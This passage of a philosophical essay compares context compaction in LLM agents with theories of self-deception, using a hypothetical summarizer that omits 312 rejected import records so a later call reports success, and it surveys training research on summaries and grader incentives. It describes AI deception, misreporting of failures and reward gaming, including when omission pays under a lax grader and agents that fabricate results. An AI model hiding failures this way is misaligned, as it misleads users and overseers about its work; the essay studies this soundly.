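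The two barriers also let different things through. Davidson's boundary blocks reasons but not causes, so the exiled thought can still shape what Carlos believes without justifying it. In compaction, a piece of text crosses the barrier. The actor reads "The customer import was run" and treats it as evidence about the import, much as it would treat a note from a colleague. So the actor has a reason for its belief, though an imperfect one.

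The two calls resemble the gardener and the neighbor. In the deliberate variant, the summarizer's goal of having the next stage report success causes the actor's belief but isn't the actor's reason for it. The actor's reason is the sentence in the summary. Davidson introduced the flower as a case that needs no explaining, then argued that a single mind can contain something similar. Because compaction involves two separate calls, it can be compared directly with the flower case, without his further argument about a single mind.

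### No irrationality left to explain

Davidson divided the mind to explain irrationality, so on his account there is no reason to divide it if nobody is irrational. The summarizer in the deliberate variant isn't irrational, because it represents the import as incomplete throughout and is never misled by its own omission. It may be doing something wrong, but that wouldn't make it irrational. The actor was hasty in taking "run" to mean "complete", but it didn't set aside any evidence it had. Davidson says that people who bring about a belief in themselves and later forget the evidence against it are not irrational in their new state of mind. The actor is even less open to the charge of irrationality, since the evidence was never in its context.

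The searchable setup gives some reason to doubt this verdict, because the requirement of total evidence concerns "available" evidence, and one query would have brought up the rejection. In a footnote about a parallel rule for action, Davidson asks whether available information includes what the agent could obtain, but he leaves the question open. If obtainable information counts, the actor breaks the requirement unknowingly. Carlos, by contrast, judges that his evidence as a whole points to failure and believes otherwise. The actor makes no such judgment, because it doesn't know what a search would find.

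Davidson also says that someone who believes a false newspaper report isn't self-deceived, even though he picked up the paper on purpose. A self-deceiver has to intend the deception. When an actor reads its summary and believes it, the actor is in the newspaper reader's position, whatever the summarizer intended.

The actor could be irrational in a slightly different case. Suppose the harness keeps some recent messages word for word, including the database's rejection. The actor now has both the rejection and the summary's favorable sentence in one context, and it still tells the user that all the records are in. Even this need not be self-deception, since the actor may have overlooked the rejection. Davidson recalls a safari guide in Kenya who had a high voice, wore a skirt and was named Helen. He took her for a man until his companion corrected him, because he had overlooked the evidence.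 He calls this stupid, but says it would have been a simple case of self-deception only if he had considered that the guide was a woman and rejected the idea in spite of the evidence.

An actor would come close to Carlos if it considered the 312 rejected records, granted that they probably aren't in the database, and then came to believe that the import is complete because that is the better thing to believe. This would all happen within a single call, without compaction. If language models ever deceive themselves in Davidson's sense, we are most likely to find it within one context, where both beliefs can be present, rather than across two.

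### The stronger accounts fit better, at a price

The mildest account fits the two calls badly, but the bolder ones fit better. According to Van Leeuwen, a deceiving sub-system in a person would need to have the goal of deceiving, believe the opposite of what it gets the main system to believe, be able to pass information to the main system, and know what the main system already knows. He finds it hard to accept that anyone's mind works this way.

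A summarizer fits most of this description because of how the agent works. Its output goes straight into the actor's context and makes up much of it, so the summarizer can largely predict what the actor will know. It also has the rejection message in its own context. Only the goal of deceiving depends on the variant. That goal is absent in the space variant and doubtful in the tilt variant, while in the deliberate variant the summarizer nearly writes it down. For the length of one call, the deliberate summarizer comes close to being one of Rorty's subagencies.

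The summarizer matches Pears's sub-system less well. That sub-system exists because of a wish for the irrational belief, and it persists to look after the main system. The summarizer runs because a token count crossed a threshold, and it finishes before the actor starts reading. It also isn't obvious whom the summarizer would comfort, since the actor has no painful memory to soothe.

A close fit with Rorty's account invites an objection that critics of strong partition raised long ago. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, Alfred Mele complained that partitioners replace self-deception with deception between little inner people, and Roy Sorensen thought this makes the problem trivial. The partitioner can answer that the little people in a human being share a body and a life. Extending that answer to two model calls takes a separate argument that the calls belong to one subject, and the barrier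 between them doesn't provide one. The more completely the harness cuts the actor off from the summarizer, the better the deception works, and the less it looks like something an agent does to itself.

### Sartre's censor

Jean-Paul Sartre attacked the idea of a divided mind in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), with Freud's censor as his target. He starts from the observation, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, that a person who lies to himself must know, as the deceiver, the truth that is hidden from him as the deceived. Freud's censor was supposed to remove this difficulty by hiding the truth for him. But Sartre argued that to hold back the right thoughts, the censor has to recognize them as the ones to hold back, so it must know what it is hiding and that it is hiding it. This moves the person's dishonesty with himself to the censor without removing it. As Marraffa states the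 general complaint, the theory explains a person through mechanisms, but has to give those mechanisms a person's knowledge and purposes to make them work.

The deliberate summarizer knows what it is hiding, in whatever sense a model call knows anything. Sartre's difficulty was that a censor and the person it censors share one consciousness, so the person should know whatever the censor knows. The summarizer and the actor have separate contexts, so the summarizer can know everything it hides and still hide it from the actor. Sartre could accept this without changing his view, since he never denied that one party can lie to another.

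In the tilt variant, something in the model responds to whether a step failed, so the model selects what to include without reasoning about what to hide. Sartre assumes that nothing can select in this way unless it understands what it is selecting, which looks too strong for trained systems. A spam filter picks out unwanted mail without understanding that the mail is unwanted, and training could similarly give a summarizer a bias against mentioning failures. Sartre's objection doesn't apply to such a bias because the bias is purely mechanical, but for the same reason it isn't obviously a deceiver.

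### Johnston's inner agents

In *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988), Mark Johnston objects that the divided mind, taken literally, "implausibly represents the self-deceiver as a victim of something like multiple-personality" (quoted by Van Leeuwen). People who deceive themselves about a driving test don't otherwise behave as if several agents lived in them, so the inner agents seem invented to save the theory.

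The harness's log shows when the summarizer started, what it received and what it wrote, so positing a separate summarizer isn't implausible. But the word "victim" still applies, and it is a bigger problem here than in the human case. If the actor is the victim of a separate call, then that call deceived it, and calling the actor a *self*-deceiver is as odd as saying that the neighbor lured herself into the garden.

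Another objection to inner agents, which Sissela Bok pressed according to Baghramian and Nicholson, is that they multiply. If a person can deceive herself only because she contains smaller selves, then perhaps each smaller self can deceive itself only by containing even smaller ones. *DJ Homunculus* (Curry, 2026), which discusses a recent book by Mugg, sets out the standard answer in philosophy of mind, that inner agents are harmless as long as they break down into simpler mechanisms that aren't agents. A summarizer does, since it is a run of a function from tokens to tokens. The regress also doesn't start if neither call deceives itself.

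Curry adds that the standard answer doesn't resolve a different worry, which is that if the little agents inside a person are in control, the person isn't. The actor does lack control in this way, whereas a person who pushes bad news to the back of her mind at least does so herself. The harness determines when the history is compacted, the summarizer determines what is kept, and the actor starts from whatever remains.

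### Talbott's innocent divisions

William Talbott, who thinks that self-deception is intentional, wanted to explain it without special compartments in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted only "innocent" divisions, which are those already needed to explain behavior unrelated to self-deception. A division proposed only to explain self-deception is suspiciously convenient. Philosophers disagree about whether human minds have suitable innocent divisions. Some point to experiments on unconscious goals, which seem to show people pursuing an aim flexibly without being aware of it. Others doubt that those experiments have much to do with self-deception.

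Compaction passes Talbott's test more easily than anything in the human literature. The harness divides a run for lack of room, whether or not any step failed, and the same division explains why an agent forgets a file name or repeats a search. A division made for an innocent reason can still be used to conceal something. An office might keep its records in two buildings for lack of space, and a clerk might use the distance to hide something. The summarizer acts similarly in the deliberate variant. Since the division would have been there anyway, the evidence of concealment has to come from what the summarizer wrote.

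That would change if agents could start compaction themselves. If an agent did so whenever its context filled up, the division would still be innocent. But if it compacted more often just after a failure, with plenty of room left, the timing would need an explanation other than lack of space.

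## Is the summary like a false note left for one's later self?

The summarizer and the actor run one after the other, so a division across time ought to suit them better than a division within one mind at one moment. Some intentionalists, the philosophers who think people typically deceive themselves on purpose, explain self-deception by a temporal partition, in which an earlier stage of a person misleads a later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Roy Sorensen's *Self-deception and scattered events* (1985) and José Luis Bermúdez's *Self-deception, intentions, and contradictory beliefs* (2000). Sorensen's title suggests the basic idea that deceiving oneself can be a single event with parts scattered over months.

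### Three people who plant false evidence

In the Encyclopedia's example, an official has done something illegal. She destroys the records and makes up diary entries and emails that clear her, knowing that she will probably forget doing this within a few months. When investigators accuse her a year later, she has forgotten. She goes through the fabricated evidence and concludes that she had no part in the affair.

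Davidson gives a smaller case in a footnote to *Deception and Division*. Someone dreads a meeting scheduled a year ahead, so he writes the wrong date in his appointment book, counting on his bad memory to make him forget he did so. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, describes Ike, a forgetful prankster who is good at imitating handwriting and likes to put false entries in his friends' diaries. One day Ike plays the trick on himself, writing that he was particularly brilliant in class. He knows that this is false and expects to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it.

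The delay removes both paradoxes. Ike disbelieves the sentence when he writes it and believes it when he reads it, so he never holds the two beliefs together, and the static paradox doesn't arise. The dynamic paradox doesn't arise either, because Ike has to know his plan only on the first day and be ignorant of it only weeks later. Davidson makes a similar point about lying. A liar has to hide his intention to misrepresent what he believes. Nobody can act on an intention while intending not to recognize it, but a person can hide a present intention from his future self.

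Philosophers disagree about what to call these cases. Davidson says that the wrong date is "not a pure case of self-deception", because the intention that produced the belief doesn't sustain it a year later and nothing about the episode has to be irrational. Mele holds that Ike has intentionally deceived himself, since he would have intentionally deceived a friend by writing the same thing in the friend's diary, but adds that such cases are remote from ordinary self-deception. Mele cites Davidson, and Brian McLaughlin's 1988 discussion of similar cases, for the view that Ike deceives himself but that this isn't a case of self-deception at all.

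### What finishes the job

All three people stop working on the deception long before it succeeds, and it succeeds because they forget. Johnston called such processes "autonomous means", because they operate without the person keeping the intention in mind. The Encyclopedia lists the normal fading of memory and the tendency to believe what one practices. An atheist who decides that believing in God is the best bet might use the second to acquire that belief. She may remember the whole plan afterwards and conclude that God's grace led her to the truth by a misguided path.

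The harness supplies an autonomous means too, since it removes the old history whether or not the summarizer has hidden anything. Although the harness is software outside the model and the official's memory is her own, she doesn't control her forgetting either. She predicts it and plans around it, and a summarizer can do the same if its prompt explains that a later call will continue from the summary. The actor's tendency to fill a gap with the most likely guess is another autonomous means, since it turned "run" into "complete" without further intervention.

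The two kinds of forgetting work differently, though. Davidson's forgetful person risks remembering the trick, because a colleague might mention the right date or his own handwriting might remind him. Compaction removes everything the harness doesn't keep, all at once, and leaves the actor no faint memory that a cue could revive. The official also has months to confess or reconstruct the records, while the summarizer's call ends when the summary does.

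If the rejection message survives somewhere the actor looks, the false note fails at once. In the searchable setup, the run is like an official who forges her diary but leaves the original records in the filing cabinet.

George Ainslie, in a commentary published with Mele's article, observes that people are much less able to manipulate what they will later know than to defraud someone else. He thinks self-deceivers mostly manipulate how they interpret information. In compaction, by contrast, the summarizer has more power over the actor's information than most swindlers have over their victims'. It has less control over how the actor interprets that information, since an actor that read the same sentence more skeptically would have counted the rows.

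The deliberate variant also can't work the way the atheist's project does. The atheist can remember her plan because it contains no evidence against God. The summarizer's plan, as written in its reasoning, mentions the 312 rejected records, so if the harness passed that reasoning on, the actor would learn about the failure along with the plan.

### The intention at the start

The official, Davidson's forgetful person and Ike each start out intending a later self to believe something false. Of the three variants of the import story, only the deliberate one has anything similar. The summarizer in the space variant was not trying to influence what the actor would believe.

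The tilt variant is closer to a second version of Ike that Mele describes in a note. This Ike was embarrassed by his performance in class and means the entry as a joke. He also strongly wishes to see himself as exceptionally intelligent, and this wish helps to explain why he wrote the entry, although he would need psychotherapy to discover this. Mele asks whether readers who were reluctant to call the first version self-deception would be more willing to call this one that. Some probably would, because a wish that shapes the record without the writer's knowledge feels more familiar than a prank. If so, a conscious plan may matter less to our idea of self-deception than the diary cases suggest. But for the comparison to apply, a trained tendency to omit failures would have to count as something like a wish.

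Even the deliberate summarizer doesn't have quite the same intention as Ike. Its written reasoning is about getting the next stage to report success, so the actor's false belief is a means of misleading the user. Davidson describes this arrangement in his essay on Reagan and the arms-for-hostages deal. Suppose Reagan persuaded himself that there had been no such deal because he wanted to mislead investigators and the public. He would then have lied to a messenger, his future self, expecting the messenger to repeat in good faith what he knew to be false. The actor at step 75 is in the messenger's position. Davidson doubts that anyone can literally lie to himself, because the person would have to both recognize and fail to recognize the same intention. He prefers to say that Reagan was self-deceived. But his objection doesn't apply when the recipient is a separate call.

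Bermúdez argues, in another commentary on Mele's article, that a self-deceiver only has to intend to make himself believe *p*, whether or not *p* is true. He needn't intend the belief to be false. This weaker requirement fits the deliberate summarizer well, because its aim is to have success reported, not to create a false belief for its own sake.

Bermúdez also denies that people always know what they are doing when they do it intentionally. An intentionalist could therefore say that the summarizer in the tilt variant intended to mislead without representing the intention in its reasoning. Mele accepts that people can have hidden intentions but sees no good reason to posit them in ordinary self-deception, where a motivated bias explains the same behavior. His view seems right here as well, since a bias from training would produce the tilt variant's omissions without any plan.

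### Trusting one's own record

Ike believes the diary entry because he takes it for his own. He assumes the writer was in the classroom and had no reason to make things up. Because he is a prankster himself, he would suspect a prank if the same sentence were in a friend's handwriting.

The actor's trust doesn't depend on authorship in this way. In the two-model setup, a different model writes the summary, but if the wording is the same and the harness doesn't label the author, the actor receives the same context as if it had written the summary itself. It will be just as inclined to say that all the records are in. A prompt that presents the summary as the actor's own earlier work might make the actor more or less trusting, and a developer could measure this by changing only the label. Until somebody does, the part of the diary cases that depends on trusting *oneself* has no clear counterpart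 in compaction.

Another difference is that the date in the appointment book and Ike's entry are false, while "The customer import was run" is true. A better human parallel would be someone who leaves the dreaded meeting out of the book. A year later he finds a blank day and assumes he is free, which is reasonable only if he normally writes down every meeting. The actor similarly relies on the summary being complete, and that is risky given how often summarizers dropped users' instructions in the measurements above.

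### A belief without tension

The official's case is unlike most self-deception. The Encyclopedia mentions a philosopher who convinces herself that her article is excellent while reading accurate criticisms of it in a rejection letter. She doesn't need to wait for her memory to fail. The Encyclopedia also reports Neil Levy's view that many drawn-out cases lack the opacity, indirection and tension of everyday self-deception. When the investigators question the official, she is simply wrong and isn't avoiding anything.

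In his commentary on Mele, Kent Bach explains why the tension matters. For a self-deceiver, he says, the truth is "dangerously close at hand". A man whose wife is having an affair may treat the evidence in a biased way and so believe that she is faithful. But Bach wouldn't count him as self-deceived if he had no tendency to think about the matter again. For Bach, the man is a self-deceiver because the thought of the affair keeps coming up and he keeps having to get rid of it.

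The actor at step 75 has no such thought to get rid of. The deliberate summarizer does have the truth available, but it writes the thought down and acts on it rather than resisting it. On Bach's view, then, neither call behaves like the betrayed husband.

In his reply to Mele, Robert Audi distinguishes self-caused deception from self-deception, and he thinks Ike's case is only the former. He imagines someone who, for money, does something designed to give her a false belief later. If she plants evidence so good that she ends up believing the claim wholeheartedly, she is then in the same condition as anyone else with an ordinary false belief and seemingly adequate evidence. Audi thinks self-deception depends mainly on the state a person ends up in, not on how she got there. He even says that if he is self-deceived, a perfect replica of him would be self-deceived from the moment of its creation.

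A perfect replica of a person is only hypothetical, but a tester could easily replicate the actor by pasting the context from step 75 into a new call of the same model, with no database, import or summarizer behind it. The replica would be in the same state as the actor, and just as likely to tell the user that all the records are in. It would be odd to call the replica self-deceived, since the tester merely gave it a misleading text. By Audi's principle, the actor isn't self-deceived either, even in the deliberate variant.

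### The intentionalist reply

The replica argument works only if self-deception does not depend on history, and Audi himself calls that claim controversial. Some other conditions do depend on history, such as sunburn. Two patches of red skin can look the same under a microscope although only one is a sunburn, because only one was caused by the sun. An intentionalist can likewise say that the pasted call and the actor have the same belief, but only the actor's came from self-deception.

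Davidson gives this reply some support. He grants that Pears's forgetful self-deceiver succeeds, but adds that this kind of success makes self-deception a process and not a state. So an intentionalist could claim that a process of self-deception runs from step 60 to step 75, even though no call is ever in a self-deceived state. This is probably the best case for calling the false report self-deception. It also fits the observation in Griffioen (2010), *The irrational project*, that a person may respond quite rationally to the evidence she has because some bias distorted that evidence before she assessed it.

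Winchell (2015), in *Paradigmatic Self-Deception*, argues that the most serious cases of self-deception tend to be spread over time, which counts against the charge that real self-deception happens in an instant. He draws on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. But Winchell also thinks that such cases take significant effort to sustain, and this separates them from the planted notes. Griffioen describes a neurologist, Parker, who has the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and blames them on stress. She reports that some philosophers would consider it essential to his self-deception that he avoids discussing the symptoms with his colleagues. Ike needs no such continuing effort, because he writes one sentence and can then forget about it.

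A single compaction is like Ike's sentence, but an agent that compacts many times could come closer to Parker. At step 80, for example, the agent might open a log and find the rejection, only for the next summary to leave it out again. At step 130 the user asks about a missing customer and the agent finds the rejection once more, but the following summary omits it too. Something in the run is now removing the truth each time the agent rediscovers it. Lack of space might still explain this, especially if the same summaries also drop other rediscovered facts. A researcher with the full transcripts could check by comparing how often summaries omit rediscovered failures with how often they omit other rediscovered facts of equal importance.

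### Whose diary is it?

Ike deceives a friend if he writes a false sentence in the friend's diary, and deceives himself if he writes it in his own. The only difference is who will read it. Philosophers who use these examples don't have to argue that the writer and reader of Ike's own diary are the same person, because a few weeks later Ike has the same body, the same friends and most of the same memories. Anyone who applies the examples to compaction does have to argue that the model call that writes the summary and the one that reads it are the same self.

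Sharing a model can't be enough to make two calls the same subject. A popular model may be answering thousands of people at once, and if shared parameters were enough, the summarizer would be the same subject as every one of those calls, and misleading any of them would be self-deception. In the two-model setup, the calls don't share a model, yet the user sees one continuous piece of work. If the summary still counts as a note to oneself there, the subject has to be something like the whole run, held together by the harness and the text it saves.

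The saved text is an awkward basis for the analogy because the summary is a large part of it. The official would be the same person if she had never kept a diary, but the actor is connected to the first sixty steps only through the summary and whatever else survives compaction. If the summary makes the actor a later stage of the same subject, then the same text both misleads the actor and makes the deception *self*-deception. To avoid this, the analogy needs another connection between the calls that is strong enough to make them stages of one subject without the summary.

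The comparison also requires the summarizer's intention to be about itself. Ike wants to fool himself, and he knows that he will be the one reading the diary. The deliberate summarizer writes about what "the next stage" will report, which could just as well refer to someone else. Even if it had written "so that I report success", it might only have been echoing the "you" in its prompt.

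## Is the failure left out for a motive, or just left out?

Ike and the official each planned the trick they played on themselves. Mele thinks ordinary self-deceivers don't plan such tricks. On his deflationary account, a person deceives herself when a desire biases how she handles evidence and so leads her to a false belief, even if she never believed the truth. The tilt variant of the import story therefore matters most now, because its summarizer has no plan but still omits failures more readily than equally important facts.

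### Mele's six conditions

Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, lists six conditions and holds that anyone who meets all of them enters self-deception in acquiring a belief *p*. In Davidson's conditions *p* was the unwelcome truth, but here it is the false belief the person acquires, so for the import *p* is now "all the records are in the database".

1. The belief that *p* is false.
2. The person treats data that bear on *p*, or seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
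3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal ("nondeviant") way.
4. The data she has at the time support not-*p* better than *p*.
5. She consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that not-*p*.
6. She reaches the belief by "reflective, critical reasoning", and she is wrong to think that this reasoning is properly directed.

The third condition rules out flukes, as when a man's wishful reading of a letter makes him so happy that he trips, hits his head and wakes up with the belief. Mele added the last two conditions to satisfy critics. Some of them, including Audi and Bach, hold that a self-deceiver must be under some tension. The fifth condition requires her to suspect that she is wrong, and people who suspect this usually feel tension. Mele doesn't think tension is necessary. The sixth condition rules out an example from Dion Scott-Kakures, in which a hungry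 cat mishears a noise as food falling into her bowl and runs toward it. Hunger biased what the cat heard, but few people would say she deceived herself.

The table shows how the conditions apply to the tilt variant, on the provisional assumption that a trained tendency to omit failures counts as a motive.

| Condition | Summarizer (step 60) | Actor (step 75) | Both, taken as one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
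| 1. False belief | No, it represents the import as incomplete | Yes | Yes, from step 75 |
| 2. Motivated bias in treating data | Yes | Not shown: "complete" may just be the likeliest guess from "run" | Yes, at step 60 |
| 3. The bias causes the belief normally | No, it acquires no false belief | No, unless its own guess was biased | Arguable: the bias works by removing data |
| 4. Data favor not-*p* | Yes | No | Only if a stored transcript counts as data the subject has |
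| 5. Conscious belief that not-*p* may be true | Yes, or something stronger | No | Not when the false belief forms |
| 6. Reflective reasoning, wrongly trusted | No | Doubtful: it makes one quick inference | Doubtful |

The two calls don't meet all six conditions, separately or together. That doesn't rule out self-deception, because Mele offers the conditions as sufficient, not necessary. He says a self-deceiver's evidence can favor the false belief. His example is Betty, who works for a political candidate and has heard rumors that he is sexist. Because she hopes he isn't, she searches his voting record for signs of good character and asks colleagues in her campaign office about him, and she misses obvious evidence that the rumors are true. The evidence she gathers may well favor her boss, but Mele still counts her as self-deceived because her hope determined which evidence she gathered.

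Betty's route to self-deception is the closest to compaction of those Mele describes. A biased process selected the actor's evidence, so that evidence favors the conclusion that the import was complete. But Betty did the selecting herself, and Mele's conditions presuppose a single person. This comparison, like the diary cases, therefore supports a verdict of self-deception only if the summarizer and the actor are one subject.

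### Why a motive matters

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sam mishears a weather forecast and tells Joan that tomorrow will be sunny. He has deceived her only in the thin sense of giving her a false belief. People innocently give themselves false beliefs too, as when they misread a timetable. An account of self-deception that doesn't require an intention to deceive therefore needs another way to distinguish Betty from someone who misreads a timetable. Deflationary philosophers use motive. Mele emphasizes desire, and others have proposed emotion or anxiety.

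The summarizer in the space variant is like Sam. The summarizer in the tilt variant is biased, but people also have biases that no wish explains. Mele lists three: people give vivid information more weight than dull information, judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and look harder for evidence that confirms a hypothesis they are testing. A summarizer could also be biased against mentioning failures without a motive, for instance because its prompt asks for next steps.

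Mele adds that desires can work through the same mechanisms, for instance by making welcome evidence more vivid. So even a researcher who finds the mechanism by which a summarizer tends to omit failures still won't know whether a motive is behind the omissions.

Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, doubts Mele's view that a motive can explain self-deception without an intention. People often strongly want something to be true without being at all biased toward believing it, so something besides the desire has to explain why it distorts belief in a particular case. Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem, and he thinks that only an intention to acquire the belief can solve it.

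Mele's reply is that people test hypotheses in ways that help them avoid the errors that would cost them most. Each of us has a confidence threshold for accepting a claim, and it rises with our aversion to believing that claim falsely. (It also depends on how much effort more information would take.) A standard formula from decision theory, which Mele doesn't use, gives the rough idea. If *C*<sub>p</sub> is the cost of falsely believing *p* and *C*<sub>not-p</sub> is the cost of falsely believing not-*p*, then accepting *p* is the cheaper bet when

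$$\Pr(p) > \frac{C_{p}}{C_{p} + C_{\text{not-}p}}$$

If falsely believing *p* and falsely believing not-*p* would be equally bad, the threshold for believing *p* is 50 percent. If falsely believing not-*p* would be four times as bad, 20 percent is enough. Mele thinks an aversion to one error can make people look for favorable evidence without calculating any of this or thinking that the search will help them avoid the error.

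The Encyclopedia illustrates the reply with the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and wants it not to come from exploited farmers. No other chocolate gives him the same pleasure, so it takes a great deal of evidence to convince him that this one comes from exploited farmers. If he also worked for a fair-trade organization and would lose credibility if he were wrong about what he eats, his desire would be just as strong, but he would take the evidence of exploitation more seriously.

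Intentionalists reply that people sometimes don't deceive themselves even when the costs are in place. But Marko Jurjako has argued that intentionalists have a selectivity problem of their own, because they need to explain why a desire produces an intention to believe in one case and not in another. Bermúdez replies that the intention comes from how someone frames the situation. A husband might see believing in his wife's fidelity as an act of loyalty, and so intend to believe in it without ever deliberating. That is plausible, but why he framed it that way still needs explaining, so the intentionalist's explanation seems no more complete than Mele's.

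Researchers can check whether a trained summarizer omits failures selectively. If training on rewards biased it toward leaving failures out, it should mostly omit failures whose mention would have lowered its reward, and keep those whose omission would have lowered it. Which failures these are depends on how the developers compute the reward.

### Rewarding the finished task

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train coding agents to write their own summaries. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the outputs that led to high rewards more likely. The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, used this method in its training.

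During training, compaction happens up to three times in a run, whenever fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context budget remain. Each run gets one reward at the end, based on whether the task was done correctly, and training applies that reward to the summary tokens as well as the action tokens. Li and colleagues did not reward summary quality separately, because a hand-designed measure may not reflect which details the later work needs.

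A summary written early in a run is a long way from the outcome, so they reduce its share of the credit:

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} \, A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

Here *A*<sup>loc</sup><sub>s,i</sub> is the credit for token *i* computed within its segment *s* of the run, *N*<sub>>s</sub> is the number of tokens the model generates after that segment, and *γλ* is a number slightly below 1. If *γλ* were 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 generated tokens would keep about 37 percent of its credit. Training therefore adjusts a summary's wording according to what happens long after it, which could make a summarizer more or less likely to mention failures.

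The prompt discourages omission by requiring the summary to cover the errors the agent encountered and how it addressed them, along with pending tasks and current work. Li and colleagues say they want unresolved errors preserved. The prompt also requires a summary from which "the next model" can continue, where Anthropic's default prompt used "you".

One experiment tested how much summaries matter by keeping the same working agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, and changing only the summarizer. It used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems whose solutions are checked by automated tests. The agent solved 49.0 percent with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5 percent with its own, and 55.5 percent with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. The difference between the best and worst summarizer is 13 tasks. Repeated runs of one setup can differ by about as much as the 1.5 points between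 the two lower scores.

Hiding failures seldom increases this reward, because the automated tests check the code, not the report. Omissions also tend to make agents repeat work. In the CompAct-Bench experiments, Chen and colleagues found repeated work in failed runs 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had a critical omission. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the trained summarizer recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had corrupted it, and the agent then repaired the file and finished the task.

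Summaries also grew longer when Li and colleagues trained on the summary tokens, and shrank when they left those tokens out of training. They had Claude Opus 5 score summaries from 79 cases on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries by agents trained with compaction averaged 3.52, against 3.30 for agents trained without it. For preserving the history of failures, the scores were 3.48 and 3.38. That gain is smaller than the one for preserving the task's requirements (4.00 against 3.67), but the difference may be noise, since even the overall gain was only just distinguishable from zero. These results show no sign that rewarding task success made summarizers drop failures.

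However, the reward reflects only what the tests check. Some of the weaker summaries listed the work as complete because tests had passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. If the final tests also miss such a requirement, leaving it out of the summary doesn't lower the reward.

### Rewarding the report

The incentive can reverse when a grader judges success by reading the report. Suppose a grader gives an average of 0.9 to a report that the import is complete and 0.5 to a report that 312 records are missing. It checks the database with probability *c*, and gives 0 to any report it finds to be false. Suppose also that the actor passes on whatever the summary implies and can't repair the import. A summary that omits the rejection leads to an average score of 0.9(1 − *c*), while one that includes it leads to 0.5. Omission scores higher if *c* is below 4/9, so the grader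 would have to check about 44 percent of reports to remove the advantage. But if an actor that knows about the rejection can repair the import and truthfully report that it is complete, it scores 0.9, and omission never scores higher.

Rewards of this kind can affect a model's reasoning as well as its answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained on feedback from users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. In their written reasoning, the models consistently justified whatever behavior had earned high reward, even if that meant misreading the situation. The paper calls this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The models are old by now, and they weren't writing summaries.

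More recent agents do hide failures from users. Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, 2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. Agents guessed results, switched sources or fabricated local files without saying so. The researchers compare them to employees who lie to their superiors to make a good impression or avoid punishment. The behavior alone doesn't show that the agents have similar motives, since a model may simply have learned that tasks end with an answer.

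### Rewarding the record

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, took the task's outcome out of the reward altogether. They trained a small summarizer, with 2 billion parameters, on how well another model could reconstruct the original history from its summaries. Their program divides the old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A second model, which doesn't change during training, tries to fill in the hidden blocks using the summary and the parts it can still see. A judging model then compares each attempt with the original, and the summary *S* earns

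$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

*Ω* is the set of hidden blocks. For each block *i*, *r*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the original content that the second model recovered, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of its attempt that the original supports. The last term penalizes length, where |*S*| is the length of the summary, *L*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum allowed and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

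This reward doesn't depend on whether the news is good or bad. A rejection and a routine log line count the same if they take up the same space and are equally hard to predict. A surprising failure is even worth mentioning, because the second model might otherwise predict that the step succeeded and do worse on both *r*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>i</sub>. But a dozen words about 312 rejected records are a tiny part of a 512-token block, so omitting them lowers the reward only slightly. A summarizer trained this way might therefore still drop the rejection, and the result would look like the space variant. The summarizer could also have inherited a bias from Qwen3.5-2B, the model that Zhang and colleagues started from.

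Their agent solved 59 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with these summaries, compared with 56 percent when it wrote its own and 63 percent with the full history. When they rewarded summaries for a judge's overall opinion of them, the score fell to 54 percent. A judge can evidently rate a summary highly even when it is less useful to the agent, though we can't tell from the scores whether the summaries left out failures.

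### Is a training pressure a motive?

Deflationary philosophers explain bias by what it does for the person, which is one reason to call the training pressure in the tilt variant a motive. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, Allison misreads the signs that her daughter has learning difficulties because believing she has none calms Allison's fear. This function explains the bias, and Allison doesn't have to intend to deceive herself. The summarizer's omissions have a function in a similar sense, since training reinforced them for what they achieved. Some philosophers even model self-deception on mechanisms of deception in non-human organisms, so a motive may not require anything like human reflection.

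However, the pressure from the reward has ended by step 60. A woman whose parents punished her for complaining may grow up reluctant to mention bad news, but the punishments aren't her motive. Her motive, if she has one, is the discomfort she now feels when about to complain. Likewise, the reward can't be the summarizer's motive, although it may have left behind a state that is one.

Such a state isn't a motive just because it is sensitive to how bad different errors would be. A manufacturer sets a smoke alarm to go off too easily because a missed fire is worse than a false alarm, but the alarm doesn't want anything.

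The two cases also differ in content. Betty hopes that her boss isn't sexist, and that is what she gets wrong. The summarizer's tilt may concern only how reports are received, not whether the records are in the database. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a motive can bias a belief without being a desire that the belief be true. Mele allows for "twisted" cases, in which people come to believe something they want to be false. A jealous husband may believe on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, because being fooled is the error he most wants to avoid.

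Perhaps the most useful distinction is between a fixed habit and a tendency that depends on what is at stake in the current run. If the summarizer always leaves out error messages, it has a bias but no motive, even if a reward in training produced the habit. If it omits failures when a favorable report would bring a benefit and includes them when it wouldn't, and does so in situations unlike those in its training, then something in it works much like a preference. This is probably a looser sense of "motive" than Mele's, since nothing has to feel good or bad to the summarizer, but it has the advantage that someone could test for it.

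### Counting omissions

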